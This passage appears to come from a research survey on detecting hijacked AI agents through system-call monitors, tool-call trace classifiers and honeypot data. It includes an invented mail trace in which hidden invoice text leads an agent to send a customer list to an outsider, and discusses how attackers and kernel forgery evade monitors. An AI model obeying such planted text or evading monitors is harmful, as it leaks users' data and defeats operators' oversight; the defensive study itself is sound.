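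| Planted text in retrieved documents misleads the agent | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Planted text changes which options the agent prefers | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

In the first row, the theft happens inside a tampered tool, so nothing about it appears in the transcript. Misleading text does change what the agent writes, but without requiring any unusual system call. An operator who collects only transcripts or only system-call records will therefore miss some attacks almost entirely.

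Those detectors had trained on the same kinds of attack they were tested on. When King and colleagues held out a whole family of attacks from training, a standard decision-tree classifier called XGBoost scored 0.75 on system calls and 0.85 on both kinds of record together. The best score, 0.92, came from a small language model they trained on system calls alone. The default rules of Falco, an open-source monitor for Linux servers, scored 0.57. Those rules describe behaviour that is suspicious on ordinary servers, but agents do much of it in legitimate work.

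Detectors can also learn patterns specific to one agent program. King and colleagues trained detectors on Claude Code sessions and then tested them on a different agent. XGBoost still scored 0.84, but another detector's score fell from 0.87 to 0.66. That detector had relied on the number of temporary files, which Claude Code always created and the other agent often did not.

Each session ran in its own container with its own tracer, so King and colleagues always knew which system calls belonged to it. They left out long-running agents and agents that share a host without this separation. An operator who runs several agents as ordinary processes on one machine would have to work out which system calls belong to which agent before using any of these detectors.

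### The behavioural twin

An operator may not know which programs are agents. Canale and Soulis studied this problem with what they call "shadow AI", the AI tools that employees install on company laptops without permission. Most of these employees mean no harm and do not hide what they are doing, so their agents are easier to find than a hijacker's.

Their central argument divides what a monitor can observe about a program into behaviour and identity. Behaviour includes which kinds of process the program starts and the number, timing and volume of its connections. Identity includes the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Call a program's behaviour β and its identity ι. Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if:

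β(a) = β(b) and ι(a) ≠ ι(b)

If two programs a and b behave identically, a detector f that uses only behaviour must give f(a) = f(b). If a is an agent and b is not, the detector will either miss the agent or flag the innocent program, however it is trained. Canale and Soulis call this result trivial. It is important because ordinary software behaves so much like an agent. Installers, build tools and administrators' scripts all download things and run commands.

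One of the pairs they tested amounts to an agent and a simple installer script, both written in Python:

| What the monitor records | Agent | Installer script |
|---|---|---|
| Main process | Python interpreter | Python interpreter |
| Child process | A command shell that stays open | A command shell that stays open |
| Connection | Encrypted, on the usual web port | Encrypted, on the usual web port |
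| Timing | One request every five seconds | One request every five seconds |
| Remote service | Anthropic's model API | The public index of Python packages |

The two programs differ only in the last row, the name of the remote service. The process tree has a likelihood ratio of 1 for this pair, so it can't change the odds that a program is the agent.

The argument is limited because real agents and installers are rarely identical, and a detector could look for finer differences, such as the steady trickle of data while a model writes its reply, or a command that starts as soon as the reply ends. Canale and Soulis tested only two simple rules, neither of which looks for such differences. One flags any interpreter with an encrypted connection and a shell among its descendants, and the other applies the same test to every program.

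### A bench of 24 programs

Their own tool, Agent Detector, considers both a program's behaviour and the identity of the services it connects to. It scans a Windows machine once an hour and compares the machine's connections with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. Each scan takes about 0.15 seconds. The tool reports a probable agent when a program is connected to one of these services and has a shell as a child or grandchild process. If a provider has published addresses that it uses only for its model, a connection to one of them is enough for a report.

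The test bench had 12 synthetic agents, which contacted real services with invalid keys and ran harmless commands. It also had nine benign programs: three twins, five ordinary developer tasks, and a script that had inherited an AI-related setting without using AI. Canale and Soulis ran each agent and program five times on one workstation with ordinary user rights. In the table, a program counts as flagged if the detector flagged it in most of the five runs.

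| Detector | Agents flagged, of 12 | Benign programs flagged, of 9 | Precision, with 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Behaviour of interpreters | 9 | 4 | 69% (39–91%) |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 | 71% (42–92%) |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 100% (74–100%) |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and npm install, a command programmers routinely use to install packages. Agent Detector flagged none of them. It reported all three AI components on the bench (a library for running models, a Model Context Protocol server and a client without tools). The table leaves these out because they are not agents.

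The bench confirms that twins defeat simple behavioural rules, but it is too small to rank the detectors. Agent Detector raised no false alarms on nine benign programs, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as about a third. The behavioural rules flagged four of the nine, so their rate could be anywhere from 14 to 79 per cent. Running the programs five times shows whether the results are repeatable but does not add new kinds of program.

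Precision also depends on how many twins the researchers chose to include. With no twins, the interpreter rule would have flagged nine agents and one benign program, for a precision of 90 per cent. With 30 twins, its precision would have been 22.5 per cent. Neither figure predicts the rule's precision on a company's laptops, because the number of twins there is unknown.

Agent Detector had a further advantage because Canale and Soulis corrected it after seeing earlier results from the same bench. One version had flagged the script with the inherited setting, and another had missed every agent whose provider used a shared delivery network. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that those cases no longer count as independent tests.

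### What the scans missed

The bench scanned each agent within seconds of its start, when it was easiest to find. Canale and Soulis ran separate experiments to test detection later in an agent's run.

An intermittent agent opens a connection only when it needs the model. Agent Detector scanned one such agent 40 times at random intervals over about seven minutes and reported it 15 times, or 38 per cent. If each scan independently had that chance of finding an agent that worked all day, eight hourly scans would find it at least once about 98 per cent of the time. But the scans may not be independent if they and the agent's requests both follow fixed timetables, because the two can stay in step. In bench tests with fixed timetables for both, the detector found the same agent in three of five runs with ordinary rights and in none of five with administrator rights, a difference caused by timing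 rather than rights.

Many providers serve customers through shared delivery networks, where the same network address may belong to an AI service and to unrelated websites. Agent Detector identifies the service from the computer's temporary record of names it recently looked up. This record expires within minutes, but a connection may last for hours. In tests with four providers, the detector could not identify any connection after 295 seconds, although all the agents were still connected. An hourly scan would therefore usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open.

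### From laptops to shared servers

The twin argument applies to any computer, including a cloud server. Expiring names are easier to handle on a cloud server because an operator can run a monitor continuously and save each name when a program looks it up. The monitor would also record short bursts of activity that occur between scans.

Knowing that a program contacts a model service is most useful on machines with a narrow purpose. If a database server that has never used AI starts contacting a model service and running shell commands, the operator has good reason to investigate. On a general-purpose cluster, however, many customers run agents legitimately, and the connection shows only that a program uses AI. A hijacked agent usually keeps contacting the same service as before, so the connection that distinguished the agent from the installer would not distinguish a hijacked agent from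 a legitimate one.

What a monitor can detect also depends on where it runs. The laptop scanner could not see agents inside virtual machines. A cloud provider monitoring the host has the same problem with tenants' virtual machines, but it can observe processes in containers because they share the host's kernel. All these tools also need that kernel to supply accurate data. *ClawGuard* (2026) points out that an intruder who gains control of the kernel can forge its records or stop its eBPF sensors from detecting activity, and proposes detecting hijacked agents from electromagnetic signals measured outside the machine.

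None of these experiments put a sensor on a compromised model server. A search of research preprints also found no such tests on Ollama, vLLM or Ray, three programs for serving models, though it did not cover security vendors' reports or LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to models. The case for monitoring model servers is therefore still theoretical.

A useful test would record servers under real traffic for weeks, including during software updates and repairs, and then stage break-ins on some of them. If 100 servers ran for 30 days without a false alarm, the false-alarm rate would probably be below 0.1 per cent per server-day. The fleet of 10,000 GPUs discussed earlier, with eight GPUs to a server, would then have at most about one false alarm a day. The actual upper limit would be higher, because results from the same server on different days are not independent.

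### Recording prompts on machines with several customers

AgentSight and AgentLoupe copy text that the customer expected to stay encrypted. On a host that runs containers for several customers, a provider with administrator rights could place the same probes on every customer's encryption library. The provider would then have their prompts and the model's replies, including any contracts, source code or medical records the agents had read.

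The copied requests would normally include the caller's API key, because programs send it with the prompt. A log that kept those keys would be a valuable target for thieves. Using an outside company's language model as the analyst adds another risk, because the provider sends that company its customers' text each time it requests an analysis.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that labels processes and files much as AgentLoupe does, but starts from the agent's process instead of a prompt, so an operator doesn't have to read prompts. The researchers tested one scripted scenario, in which an unrelated program read a file that the agent had written. They ran it 30 times with each of two versions of the tool on each of two types of computer. The tool reconstructed the whole chain every time and added 0.2 to 3.5 per cent to the running time of a separate stress test.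 The repeated runs show that the mechanism is reliable in this scenario, but provide little evidence about others. An analyst would know that the agent's activity had led to the later event, but not which prompt was responsible or what it asked for.

The results from King and colleagues suggest a compromise. XGBoost used numerical summaries, such as features of a prompt's structure and the pattern of tool calls, rather than the words of the prompts, and these raised its score from 0.75 to 0.85. A monitor could calculate such numbers and immediately discard the text, so a thief who stole the log would get much less. Customers would still have to trust the software, because it would have to read the text briefly.

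A log that leaves out the text can still identify people, since file names and commands can be revealing too. Agent Detector keeps only the names of tools and services, and removes recognisable keys from commands. But Canale and Soulis acknowledge that its hourly reports together show when each employee works with an agent. They advise employers subject to European data-protection law to tell staff about the monitoring, collect only the data they need and expect to carry out a formal privacy assessment.

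Their discussion concerns an employer and its staff. A cloud provider has a different relationship with its tenants, and the agents may handle data about the tenants' own customers. The provider could record processes and connections on every host, and let each tenant decide whether to capture prompts in its own containers and keep that log itself. This would protect tenants from one another and from the provider. But an intruder who took over a tenant's account might be able to read the log or switch it off.

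## Laboratory tests of detectors that read an agent's tool calls

Other detectors read the log of an agent's tool calls instead of its processes and connections. Researchers call the ordered log of one session a trace. Most tests of trace detectors concern indirect prompt injection.

### A mail task that becomes a data transfer

In this invented trace, an employee has asked an agent to summarise the week's messages from suppliers.

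| Step | Tool call | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search mail for this week's supplier messages | Three messages | Benign |
| 2 | Read message 1 | A delivery will be late | Benign |
| 3 | Read message 2 | An invoice, with hidden text asking for the customer list | Injection point |
| 4 | Find the file "customers" | One spreadsheet | Hijacked |
| 5 | Send the spreadsheet to an outside address | Sent | Hijacked |
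| 6 | Read message 3 | New prices for November | Benign |

Every call here is ordinary for a mail assistant. Steps 4 and 5 are suspicious only because the employee asked for a summary and the address belongs to a stranger. If the employee had asked the agent to send the customer list to a new accountant, the same two calls would have been legitimate.

In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) published 12,536 traces with a label of this kind on each of their 71,024 steps. A language model wrote all the traces, which cover email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. The attack succeeds in 5,536 of them, in one of three patterns. The agent may serve the attacker until the session ends (a full hijack), serve the attacker for one or two steps and then return to its task (a partial hijack, as above), or work normally for a while before obeying the attacker (a delayed execution).

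Pinjari and Saint-Germain give a separate label to another 1,500 traces, which contain an injection that the agent refused. A further 1,500 are "hard negatives", legitimate sessions that resemble attacks, like the message to the accountant. The language model they used to check the labels also misclassified these as attacks.

A simple classifier based on surface features detected 88.0 per cent of full hijacks but only 23.1 per cent of delayed executions and 8.2 per cent of partial hijacks, so it would probably miss the trace in the table.

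### Templates, learned models and reviewers

Some detectors learn templates from past sessions. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) splits these sessions into short sequences of steps and uses a language model to summarise the conditions for each sequence. In one example, an agent that directs patients to hospital departments normally looks up the patient's symptoms, analyses the description and then consults a department. The conditions include, for instance, that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. A session that consults a department before looking up the symptoms breaks the expected order. One that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department follows the order but breaks a condition.

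In the best hospital test, 96.7 per cent of the traces that TraceAegis flagged were abnormal, and it found 96.3 per cent of the abnormal traces. About half of the test traces were abnormal, so the false-positive rate was about 3.3 per cent. If only 2 per cent of sessions were abnormal, about 37 per cent of flagged sessions would be abnormal at the same error rates. Liu and colleagues also tested the tool on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. It detected 132 of 140 staged anomalies, but they do not report the number of false alarms for that test. All these agents follow a fixed workflow, whereas a general-purpose assistant has no standard order of steps for a detector to learn.

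Sequence models learn from labelled examples instead. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) turned the text of each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It added facts such as whether a message went to someone outside the user's known contacts, and trained a small neural network to classify the whole trace and label every step. On AgentDrift tasks held out from training, the network detected 98.6 per cent of partial hijacks and 93.2 per cent of delayed executions. It flagged 2.9 per cent of hard negatives and none of the 218 attacks the agent had refused.

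Those results may partly reflect how the traces were made. Pinjari and Saint-Germain warn that a single model generated all of them, and that a lookup table of the fictional users and organisations they contain can classify 86 per cent correctly.

A graph model represents each tool call as a point and links calls that follow one another or pass data between them. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested whether these links help. The best graph model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.917, compared with 0.896 for a similar network without links. XGBoost, a decision-tree method, scored 0.975 using embeddings of the same text and no links.

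The text mattered much more. When Zavrak gave the graph model only metadata (tool names, response lengths and a short code computed from the arguments), its score fell to 0.640. This is a problem for a provider that wants to monitor agents without reading customers' content. Even with the text, the detector found only 37 per cent of 57 attacks that changed only a tool's arguments, because altering one file name or identifier barely changes the embedding.

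Simpler text classifiers count words and pairs of words, then learn which are more common in attacked sessions. They can recognise familiar attack phrases but do not represent what the user wanted.

Meta's AlignmentCheck uses a language model to compare each of an agent's actions with the user's request. The model receives the request and a list of what the agent has done, then judges whether the newest action serves the request or some other purpose. In the mail trace, it would receive the request for a summary and the call that sent out the spreadsheet. It does not receive the results of tool calls, so it never reads the planted text. Each action reviewed requires one model call.

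### The source of a 66.7 per cent false-positive rate

Zavrak cites earlier work with a false-positive rate of 66.7 per cent on legitimate traces. The figure comes from Del Rosario (2026), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, who trained a language model with 8 billion weights to label workflow traces "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious". (Zavrak's comparison table wrongly lists the method as XGBoost and random forest.)

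The test had only 30 traces, half of them malicious. The model labelled 10 of the 15 benign traces malicious, a false-positive rate of 66.7 per cent, and the other five suspicious. It labelled nine of the malicious traces malicious and six suspicious. It never used the label "benign", and it used "malicious" slightly more often for benign traces than for malicious ones. With so few traces, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 38 to 88 per cent.

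Del Rosario blames the training data, about 90 per cent of which concerned attacks. It included so few ordinary workflows that the model classified a sequence of database query, PDF and email as data theft. Telling the model that most business workflows are harmless, and giving it examples, did not change the results. The 66.7 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that this model was badly trained, but it isn't much evidence about how other trace detectors perform.

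### An audit of eleven evaluations

Abbasi and colleagues examined how researchers test trace detectors. They searched for relevant work up to September 2026 and found eleven evaluations, including those of TraceAegis, DriftNet and Zavrak's detectors. They describe this as an audit rather than a systematic review, so they may have missed some evaluations.

In test sets with both attacked and legitimate samples, 16 to 86 per cent of the samples were attacks or other anomalies. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share to show how the detectors would perform if attacks were rare. Six did not test the detector on data from a second benchmark or source, and the other five did so only in part. Only one addressed attackers who adapt to the detector.

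Zavrak's main dataset is at the top of the range, with 3,797 attacked sessions and 605 legitimate ones. XGBoost detected 92.7 per cent of the attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1 per cent of the legitimate ones. If 2 per cent of sessions were attacked, about 21 per cent of the sessions it flagged at those rates would be real attacks.

### Two benchmarks and a fixed threshold

Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on AgentDrift and AgentDojo. AgentDojo places agents in simulated offices, banks, travel services and Slack workspaces, and checks whether planted instructions succeed. They used recorded sessions from five commercial models. After removing sessions with fewer than two tool calls, they had 2,294 compromised sessions, 392 benign ones and 4,987 in which the attack failed.

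They compared several kinds of detector. The simplest used ten measures of behaviour, such as the number of calls and the share of calls that send or change something. A second also counted how often the agent called each tool. A recurrent network used the same ten measures and the order in which the agent called the tools. Another, modelled on DriftNet, used embeddings of each step. A text classifier used word frequencies, and AlignmentCheck ran on two language models, Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

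The researchers set each trained detector's threshold to flag 80 per cent of the attacked traces in the training data, and did not adjust it for the main tests. AlignmentCheck kept its built-in rule, which flags a session if the reviewing model flags any action in it. Every detector analysed sessions only after they had finished, so it could alert an operator to a hijacking but not prevent it.

### Twelve false alerts for every true one

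The table gives results for new AgentDrift traces from the same domains as the training data. The last column assumes that 2 per cent of sessions are hijacked.

| Detector | Area under the curve | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
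| Word frequencies | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | At least 77% |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

In 1,000 sessions, 20 of them hijacked, the detector that combines behaviour and tool counts would raise about 203 alerts. About 15 would be true, so there would be 12 false alerts for every true one. If 1 session in 1,000 were hijacked, 0.4 per cent of the detector's alerts would be true.

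Precision also depended heavily on which legitimate sessions were in the test. The same detector flagged 11.8 per cent of ordinary benign traces and 38.7 per cent of hard negatives. At a 2 per cent attack rate, its precision would be 11.7 per cent if all legitimate sessions were ordinary and 3.9 per cent if all were hard negatives. Precision would be nearer the lower figure at a company whose staff often send files to new contacts.

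The word-frequency classifier scored very well because it had learned quirks in how the traces were written. The word "2026" appeared in 74 per cent of benign training traces but only 5 per cent of attacked ones, making it the strongest sign of a legitimate session. Many other words gave similar clues, and removing all the digits hardly changed the score.

### When the agent gets new tools

A company may give its agent a new calendar, database or payment service at any time. Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect of new tools using tool coverage, the share of calls in a test set that use a tool found in the benign training traces. In the mail example, four of the six calls read or send mail, so coverage would be 67 per cent if the detector had trained on those two tools but not on the search tools.

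They lowered coverage by hiding the names of randomly chosen tools at test time, leaving everything else in the traces unchanged.

| Detector | Area, all tools known | Area, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

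The ranking of the three detectors reversed when they recognised none of the tools instead of all of them, and the recurrent network went from best to worst. The more complicated detectors lost their advantage when they recognised only about half of the tools, so an operator could lose that advantage by replacing half of an agent's tools.

The reversal also appeared in a second test, in which detectors trained on four AgentDrift domains were tested on the fifth. The domains share no tools, so coverage was zero. The recurrent network scored between 0.639 and 0.736, while AlignmentCheck with Llama, which needs no training on the tools, scored between 0.829 and 0.925. But AlignmentCheck also relies on the meaning of tool names, and its score on ordinary AgentDrift traces fell from 0.856 to 0.765 when Abbasi and colleagues hid the names.

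#### Why unfamiliar tools look like attacks

The tool-count detector adds up evidence from each tool. If legitimate sessions in the training data often check a calendar, for example, the detector rates a session that never does as slightly more likely to be an attack. In a company whose tools are all new to the detector, every session has a count of zero for every familiar tool, so these small increases accumulate. In the five-domain test, they multiplied the detector's estimated odds of an attack by between five and seven for every session, attacked or not.

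This shift raises false alarms, but it can't change the ranking because it is the same for every session. The ranking gets worse because the detector learned its weights for behaviour alongside tool counts, and those weights work less well without the counts.

The recurrent network represents each familiar tool with a set of numbers that it adjusts during training. It has one extra set for unknown tools, but the training data contained none, so the network never learned how to use that set. When unknown tools appeared in a new domain, the extra set shifted the network's scores for legitimate sessions far towards an attack verdict.

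Dropout, which hides some inputs during training, corrects much of this. Abbasi and colleagues replaced each tool name with the "unknown" marker 20 per cent of the time, so the network had to learn to classify sessions with names missing. Its score with no known tools rose from 0.674 to 0.794, still slightly below that of the detector that used behaviour alone. Its false-positive rate stayed between 5 and 7 per cent at every level of coverage, and its score on familiar tools did not fall.

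The detector with tool counts was trained on the original data plus a second copy with every count set to zero. It then ranked sessions from new domains almost exactly as the behaviour detector did, which is sensible when the counts contain no information.

Dropout does not make thresholds reliable. The detector modelled on DriftNet has no untrained input, because it represents a new tool by the meaning of its name. Its false-positive rate still rose from 0.1 per cent to between 5 and 11 per cent in three new domains, and in the other two its recall fell to 34.5 and 62.0 per cent. An operator can adjust the threshold to get a manageable number of alerts, but this does not make the detector better at ranking attacks above normal activity. When Abbasi and colleagues adjusted the threshold for the recurrent network, recall at a 2 per cent attack rate fell to between 12 and 27 per cent.

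#### New tasks with familiar tools

In AgentDrift, new tasks affected detection much less than new tools did. A classifier that used only tool counts scored 0.777 on familiar tasks and 0.788 on new ones. Zavrak's metadata detector, by contrast, scored 0.898 when sessions from the same tasks appeared in both training and test data, and 0.640 when they did not.

The difference probably comes from how the datasets assign tools. All tasks in an AgentDrift domain share tools. In Zavrak's main dataset, tasks use different tools, so a detector can recognise a task from its tools and learn whether sessions of that task were usually attacked. This improves the detector's score when the data is split at random, but doesn't help it with new tasks.

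### From one benchmark to the other

Abbasi and colleagues next tested AgentDrift-trained detectors on the AgentDojo sessions. For comparison, they trained each kind of detector on AgentDojo and tested it on different AgentDojo tasks. The table gives areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---:|---:|
| Behaviour | 0.482 | 0.741 |
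| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Recurrent network | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word frequencies | 0.520 | 0.996 |

All the detectors in the first column performed at about chance level. The detector that used tool counts flagged 22.4 per cent of benign sessions and 22.5 per cent of compromised ones. The second column shows that most of these detectors could learn to classify AgentDojo sessions well, so the difficulty of the task does not explain the results in the first column.

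Even the high scores in the second column are partly misleading. Five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6 per cent of compromised AgentDojo sessions and in no benign ones, but they also appear in 94.7 per cent of sessions where the attack failed. A text classifier can therefore score almost perfectly by detecting an attempted attack, without determining whether the agent obeyed.

The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks, labels and how their sessions were produced, and Abbasi and colleagues can't say which difference caused the failure. Only 7.5 per cent of AgentDojo's tool calls used a tool from the AgentDrift training data. But unfamiliar tools cannot be the whole explanation, because the word-frequency classifier remained accurate on new tools within AgentDrift and failed on AgentDojo.

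AlignmentCheck was not trained on either benchmark, and it scored 0.930 with Llama as the reviewing model and 0.934 with Claude. It checks whether an action serves the user's request, a question that means the same thing in both benchmarks. The scores may be somewhat too high, because Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it there.

Most of the reviewer's alerts would still be false. With Llama, it flagged 90.0 per cent of compromised sessions and 17.3 per cent of benign ones, for a precision of 9.6 per cent at a 2 per cent attack rate. With Claude, it flagged only 3.8 per cent of benign sessions, for a precision of 32 per cent (confidence interval 20 to 59 per cent). But on AgentDrift, which has many benign cases that are hard to tell from attacks, Claude's precision was 5.4 per cent. An operator would need to test the reviewer on local sessions before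 relying on these figures.

Reviewing actions helped separate successful attacks from failed ones. Claude flagged 6.3 per cent of the failed attacks and Llama flagged 21.2 per cent, compared with 30.8 per cent for the text classifier trained on AgentDojo. This is useful to operators with limited staff because a session in which the agent ignored the planted text is less urgent.

### Better tests

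Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations for testing trace detectors:

1. Report precision at a fixed threshold for several realistic attack rates, along with the area under the ROC curve and a measure of ranking that takes the attack rate into account.
2. Describe the legitimate sessions in the test, and report false alarms separately for ordinary sessions and those that resemble attacks. Report recall separately for each pattern of attack.
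3. State the tool coverage of every test, and include one in which many tools are new.
4. Set thresholds without using the test data, and train with dropout if the detector may meet new tools.
5. Try a simple text classifier to find out whether wording alone gives the answers away. Also change any clues that an attacker controls and measure the effect.
6. When testing a detector on a second benchmark, also train a version on that benchmark, to check whether the detector can learn the task at all.
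7. Test ready-made reviewers in the same way, using the decision rule that comes with them.

The study transferred detectors in only one direction between one pair of benchmarks, which limits how far its numbers apply. AgentDrift's domains also share no tools, an unusually severe separation, and a similar test within AgentDojo did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the two simpler detectors. The researchers had seen earlier versions of most results before they ran the final analyses, and they had fixed only the plan for testing AlignmentCheck in advance.

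### Adaptive attackers, real fleets and thieves' own agents

An attacker who knows about a detector may change what it measures. Abbasi and colleagues altered one superficial property of the planted text, which an attacker controls, and recalculated the scores. Recall fell from 77.1 to 3.3 per cent for the detector with tool counts and from 68.2 per cent to zero for the recurrent network. They tested only the detectors and did not check whether the altered attacks would still have deceived an agent. They did not try a similar change against AlignmentCheck.

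No operator has published error rates for these detectors on a large fleet of customers' agents, and the 392 benign AgentDojo sessions are far too few to replace that data. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of about 0.8 per cent. If 1 session in 1,000 were hijacked and the detector caught 90 per cent of those, as few as 11 per cent of the sessions it flagged could be hijacked. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the 392 sessions involve the same tasks.

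These tests also assume that the person giving the instructions is entitled to give them. Suppose a thief takes over the employee's account and tells the mail agent to find the customer list and send it to an outside address. The agent makes the same two calls as in steps 4 and 5, but this time its user requested them. AlignmentCheck could correctly find that the agent was following its instructions, and the theft would go unnoticed. A template of the employee's usual tasks might flag the session as unusual. But if the thief wanted ordinary work done at the victim's expense, such as summarising documents or writing software, the trace might contain nothing unusual.

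If the thief installs a separate agent, the operator may have no trace to examine, because the thief controls the software that would keep the log. A gateway that every agent must use to call its tools would keep a record outside the thief's control. To judge that record, the operator would still need to know who started the agent and which tasks the account's owner had approved.

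## Observation of deployed systems: decoys, internet scans and production alerts

Estimates of how common hijacking is have to come from systems on the internet, because researchers choose how many attacks to put in a benchmark. Security companies and universities have set up decoy model servers to record attacks, and have scanned the internet for real servers that require no login. Cloud providers also run detectors on their customers' AI accounts, but publish little about how well the detectors work.

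### How a decoy works

A honeypot is a decoy system that looks useful to an intruder but has no legitimate users. A simple one sends fixed replies, while a more elaborate one remembers what each visitor has done and adapts its answers. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built simple and elaborate versions of Ollure, a decoy that imitates Ollama.

Ollure imitates an Ollama server without running a language model. It accepts requests on Ollama's default port, requires no password and lists models that it does not have. The more elaborate version can repeat a word or do a simple sum, because early visitors often asked for these. Ollure also waits before answering, to imitate the time a real model takes. If a visitor asks it to download a model with 8 billion weights, it waits 512 seconds before reporting that the download is complete.

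Elzer and colleagues put a copy of each version in a commercial cloud and on a university network, and ran all four for 84 days from 29 June 2026. The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 network addresses. About 79 per cent of the requests were only for the server's list of models or its Ollama version. Another 56,063 were for a model to process text, and more than half of these were arithmetic questions such as "What is 7 multiplied by 8?", whose answers are useful to a thief only as confirmation that a model is working.

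Forty-five addresses sent 3,832 requests to download models, and a few visitors tried to read password files or install cryptocurrency-mining software.

Ollure provided no computing, so it could record people looking for free computing but not using it. A thief with a real workload, such as summarising a thousand documents, would have discovered this at the first request. Ollure's counts therefore measure attempts, most of which were only checks.

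### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

The best-known count comes from *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), which reports that the security firm Pillar's decoys captured 35,000 "attack sessions" between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. The paper gives little detail about how the decoys worked, except that they imitated common mistakes in setting up AI servers, such as leaving a model server or a Model Context Protocol server open to the internet.

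Cohen and Fogel don't define a session in their summary or on the web page they published with it. The web page gives the study's length as 40 days, which would make the average 875 sessions a day. An average of 972 would mean the study lasted about 36 days.

The definition of a session greatly affects the count. Elzer and colleagues treat all requests from one address and one type of client software as a single session until 30 minutes pass without a request. A scanner that sends a greeting every 20 minutes makes 72 requests in a day, which count as one session. A scanner that sends one every 40 minutes makes only 36 requests, but they count as 36 sessions.

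The 35,000 sessions also included traffic from outside the operation in the title. Cohen and Fogel use that name for a group that finds open servers, tests them and resells access to AI models. By late January, 60 per cent of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for Model Context Protocol servers, and Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed link between the two.

Cohen and Fogel's evidence about the resale group's methods is more informative than the total. On average, the group tested a server two to eight hours after public scanning. It tried placeholder keys, asked which models were available and assessed the quality of the replies. An owner who accidentally exposes a server may therefore have only a few hours to fix the mistake before somebody tests the server. But testing a server is not the same as stealing from it, and Cohen and Fogel do not report how many of the 35,000 sessions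 went beyond testing.

### A few busy sources

Other decoys recorded similar behaviour. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* covers the security company's network of Ollama decoys. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI Live Campaigns Mapping the Internet's Exposed LLM Backends* covers decoys of LiteLLM, LangServe and the agent software OpenClaw. Elzer and colleagues also cite HIVE-AI, a decoy system that imitates five AI services.

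| Decoys | Period | Count | Sources |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Cohen and Fogel | December 2025 to January 2026 | 35,000 sessions | Several groups |
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | Two addresses produced 80,469 |
| Zenity Labs | February to June 2026 | About 60,000 checks that a server was working | 235 addresses |
| HIVE-AI | 20 days | 16,682 requests | 1,229 addresses |
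| Elzer and colleagues | June to September 2026 | 290,887 requests | 2,793 addresses; one sent 63,690 to a single decoy |

The totals are not comparable, since some count sessions and others count requests. They also depend heavily on a few sources. Two addresses produced 88 per cent of GreyNoise's sessions, all within eleven days. Without them, its count for the whole period would have been 10,934. Cohen and Fogel link one of the two addresses to the resale group, so Pillar and GreyNoise probably recorded some of the same activity, and adding their totals would count it twice.

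Some of the traffic may have been harmless. GreyNoise attributes another campaign in its data, from 62 IP addresses in 27 countries, to people who were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters. Zenity Labs is more suspicious of its own visitors, partly because other security services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses, but it concedes that none of the activity it describes is a complete attack by itself.

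A decoy's design also affects how much traffic it receives. Ollure's simple version received 203,303 requests and its elaborate version 87,584, although about the same number of addresses contacted each. Elzer and colleagues associate the higher count with automated retries and monitoring, so it does not necessarily mean that the simple version faced a greater threat.

Both companies suggest using the visitors' prompts as signatures. GreyNoise tells defenders to watch for two questions, one about the number of US states and one about counting the letter r. Zenity Labs advises treating short prompts such as "hello" as reconnaissance when they are repeated. Real users also often start conversations with a greeting, so on a server that has them, defenders must rely mainly on the repetition. One of Zenity Labs' visitors sent "Hi" to each of eight models exactly 2,619 times, which an employee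 would be unlikely to do.

### Decoys that intruders took over

Some decoys show what intruders do after breaking in. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on decoys of LiteLLM, Ollama and several programs for building agents. Intruders ran commands on some of these decoys and installed mining software. On LiteLLM decoys, they also searched for the master key. A working LiteLLM server may hold its owner's keys for several model providers, so one break-in could lead to thefts on several accounts.

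Wiz does not report how many of its decoys intruders took over, or how many attempts failed. Its examples still provide some field evidence for the model server specification described earlier. One rule in that specification was that the server may not start a shell, and Wiz recommends monitoring for shell launches because they can reveal a break-in regardless of how the intruder got in. But decoys have no legitimate users or administrators, so they provide no false-positive rate for the rule.

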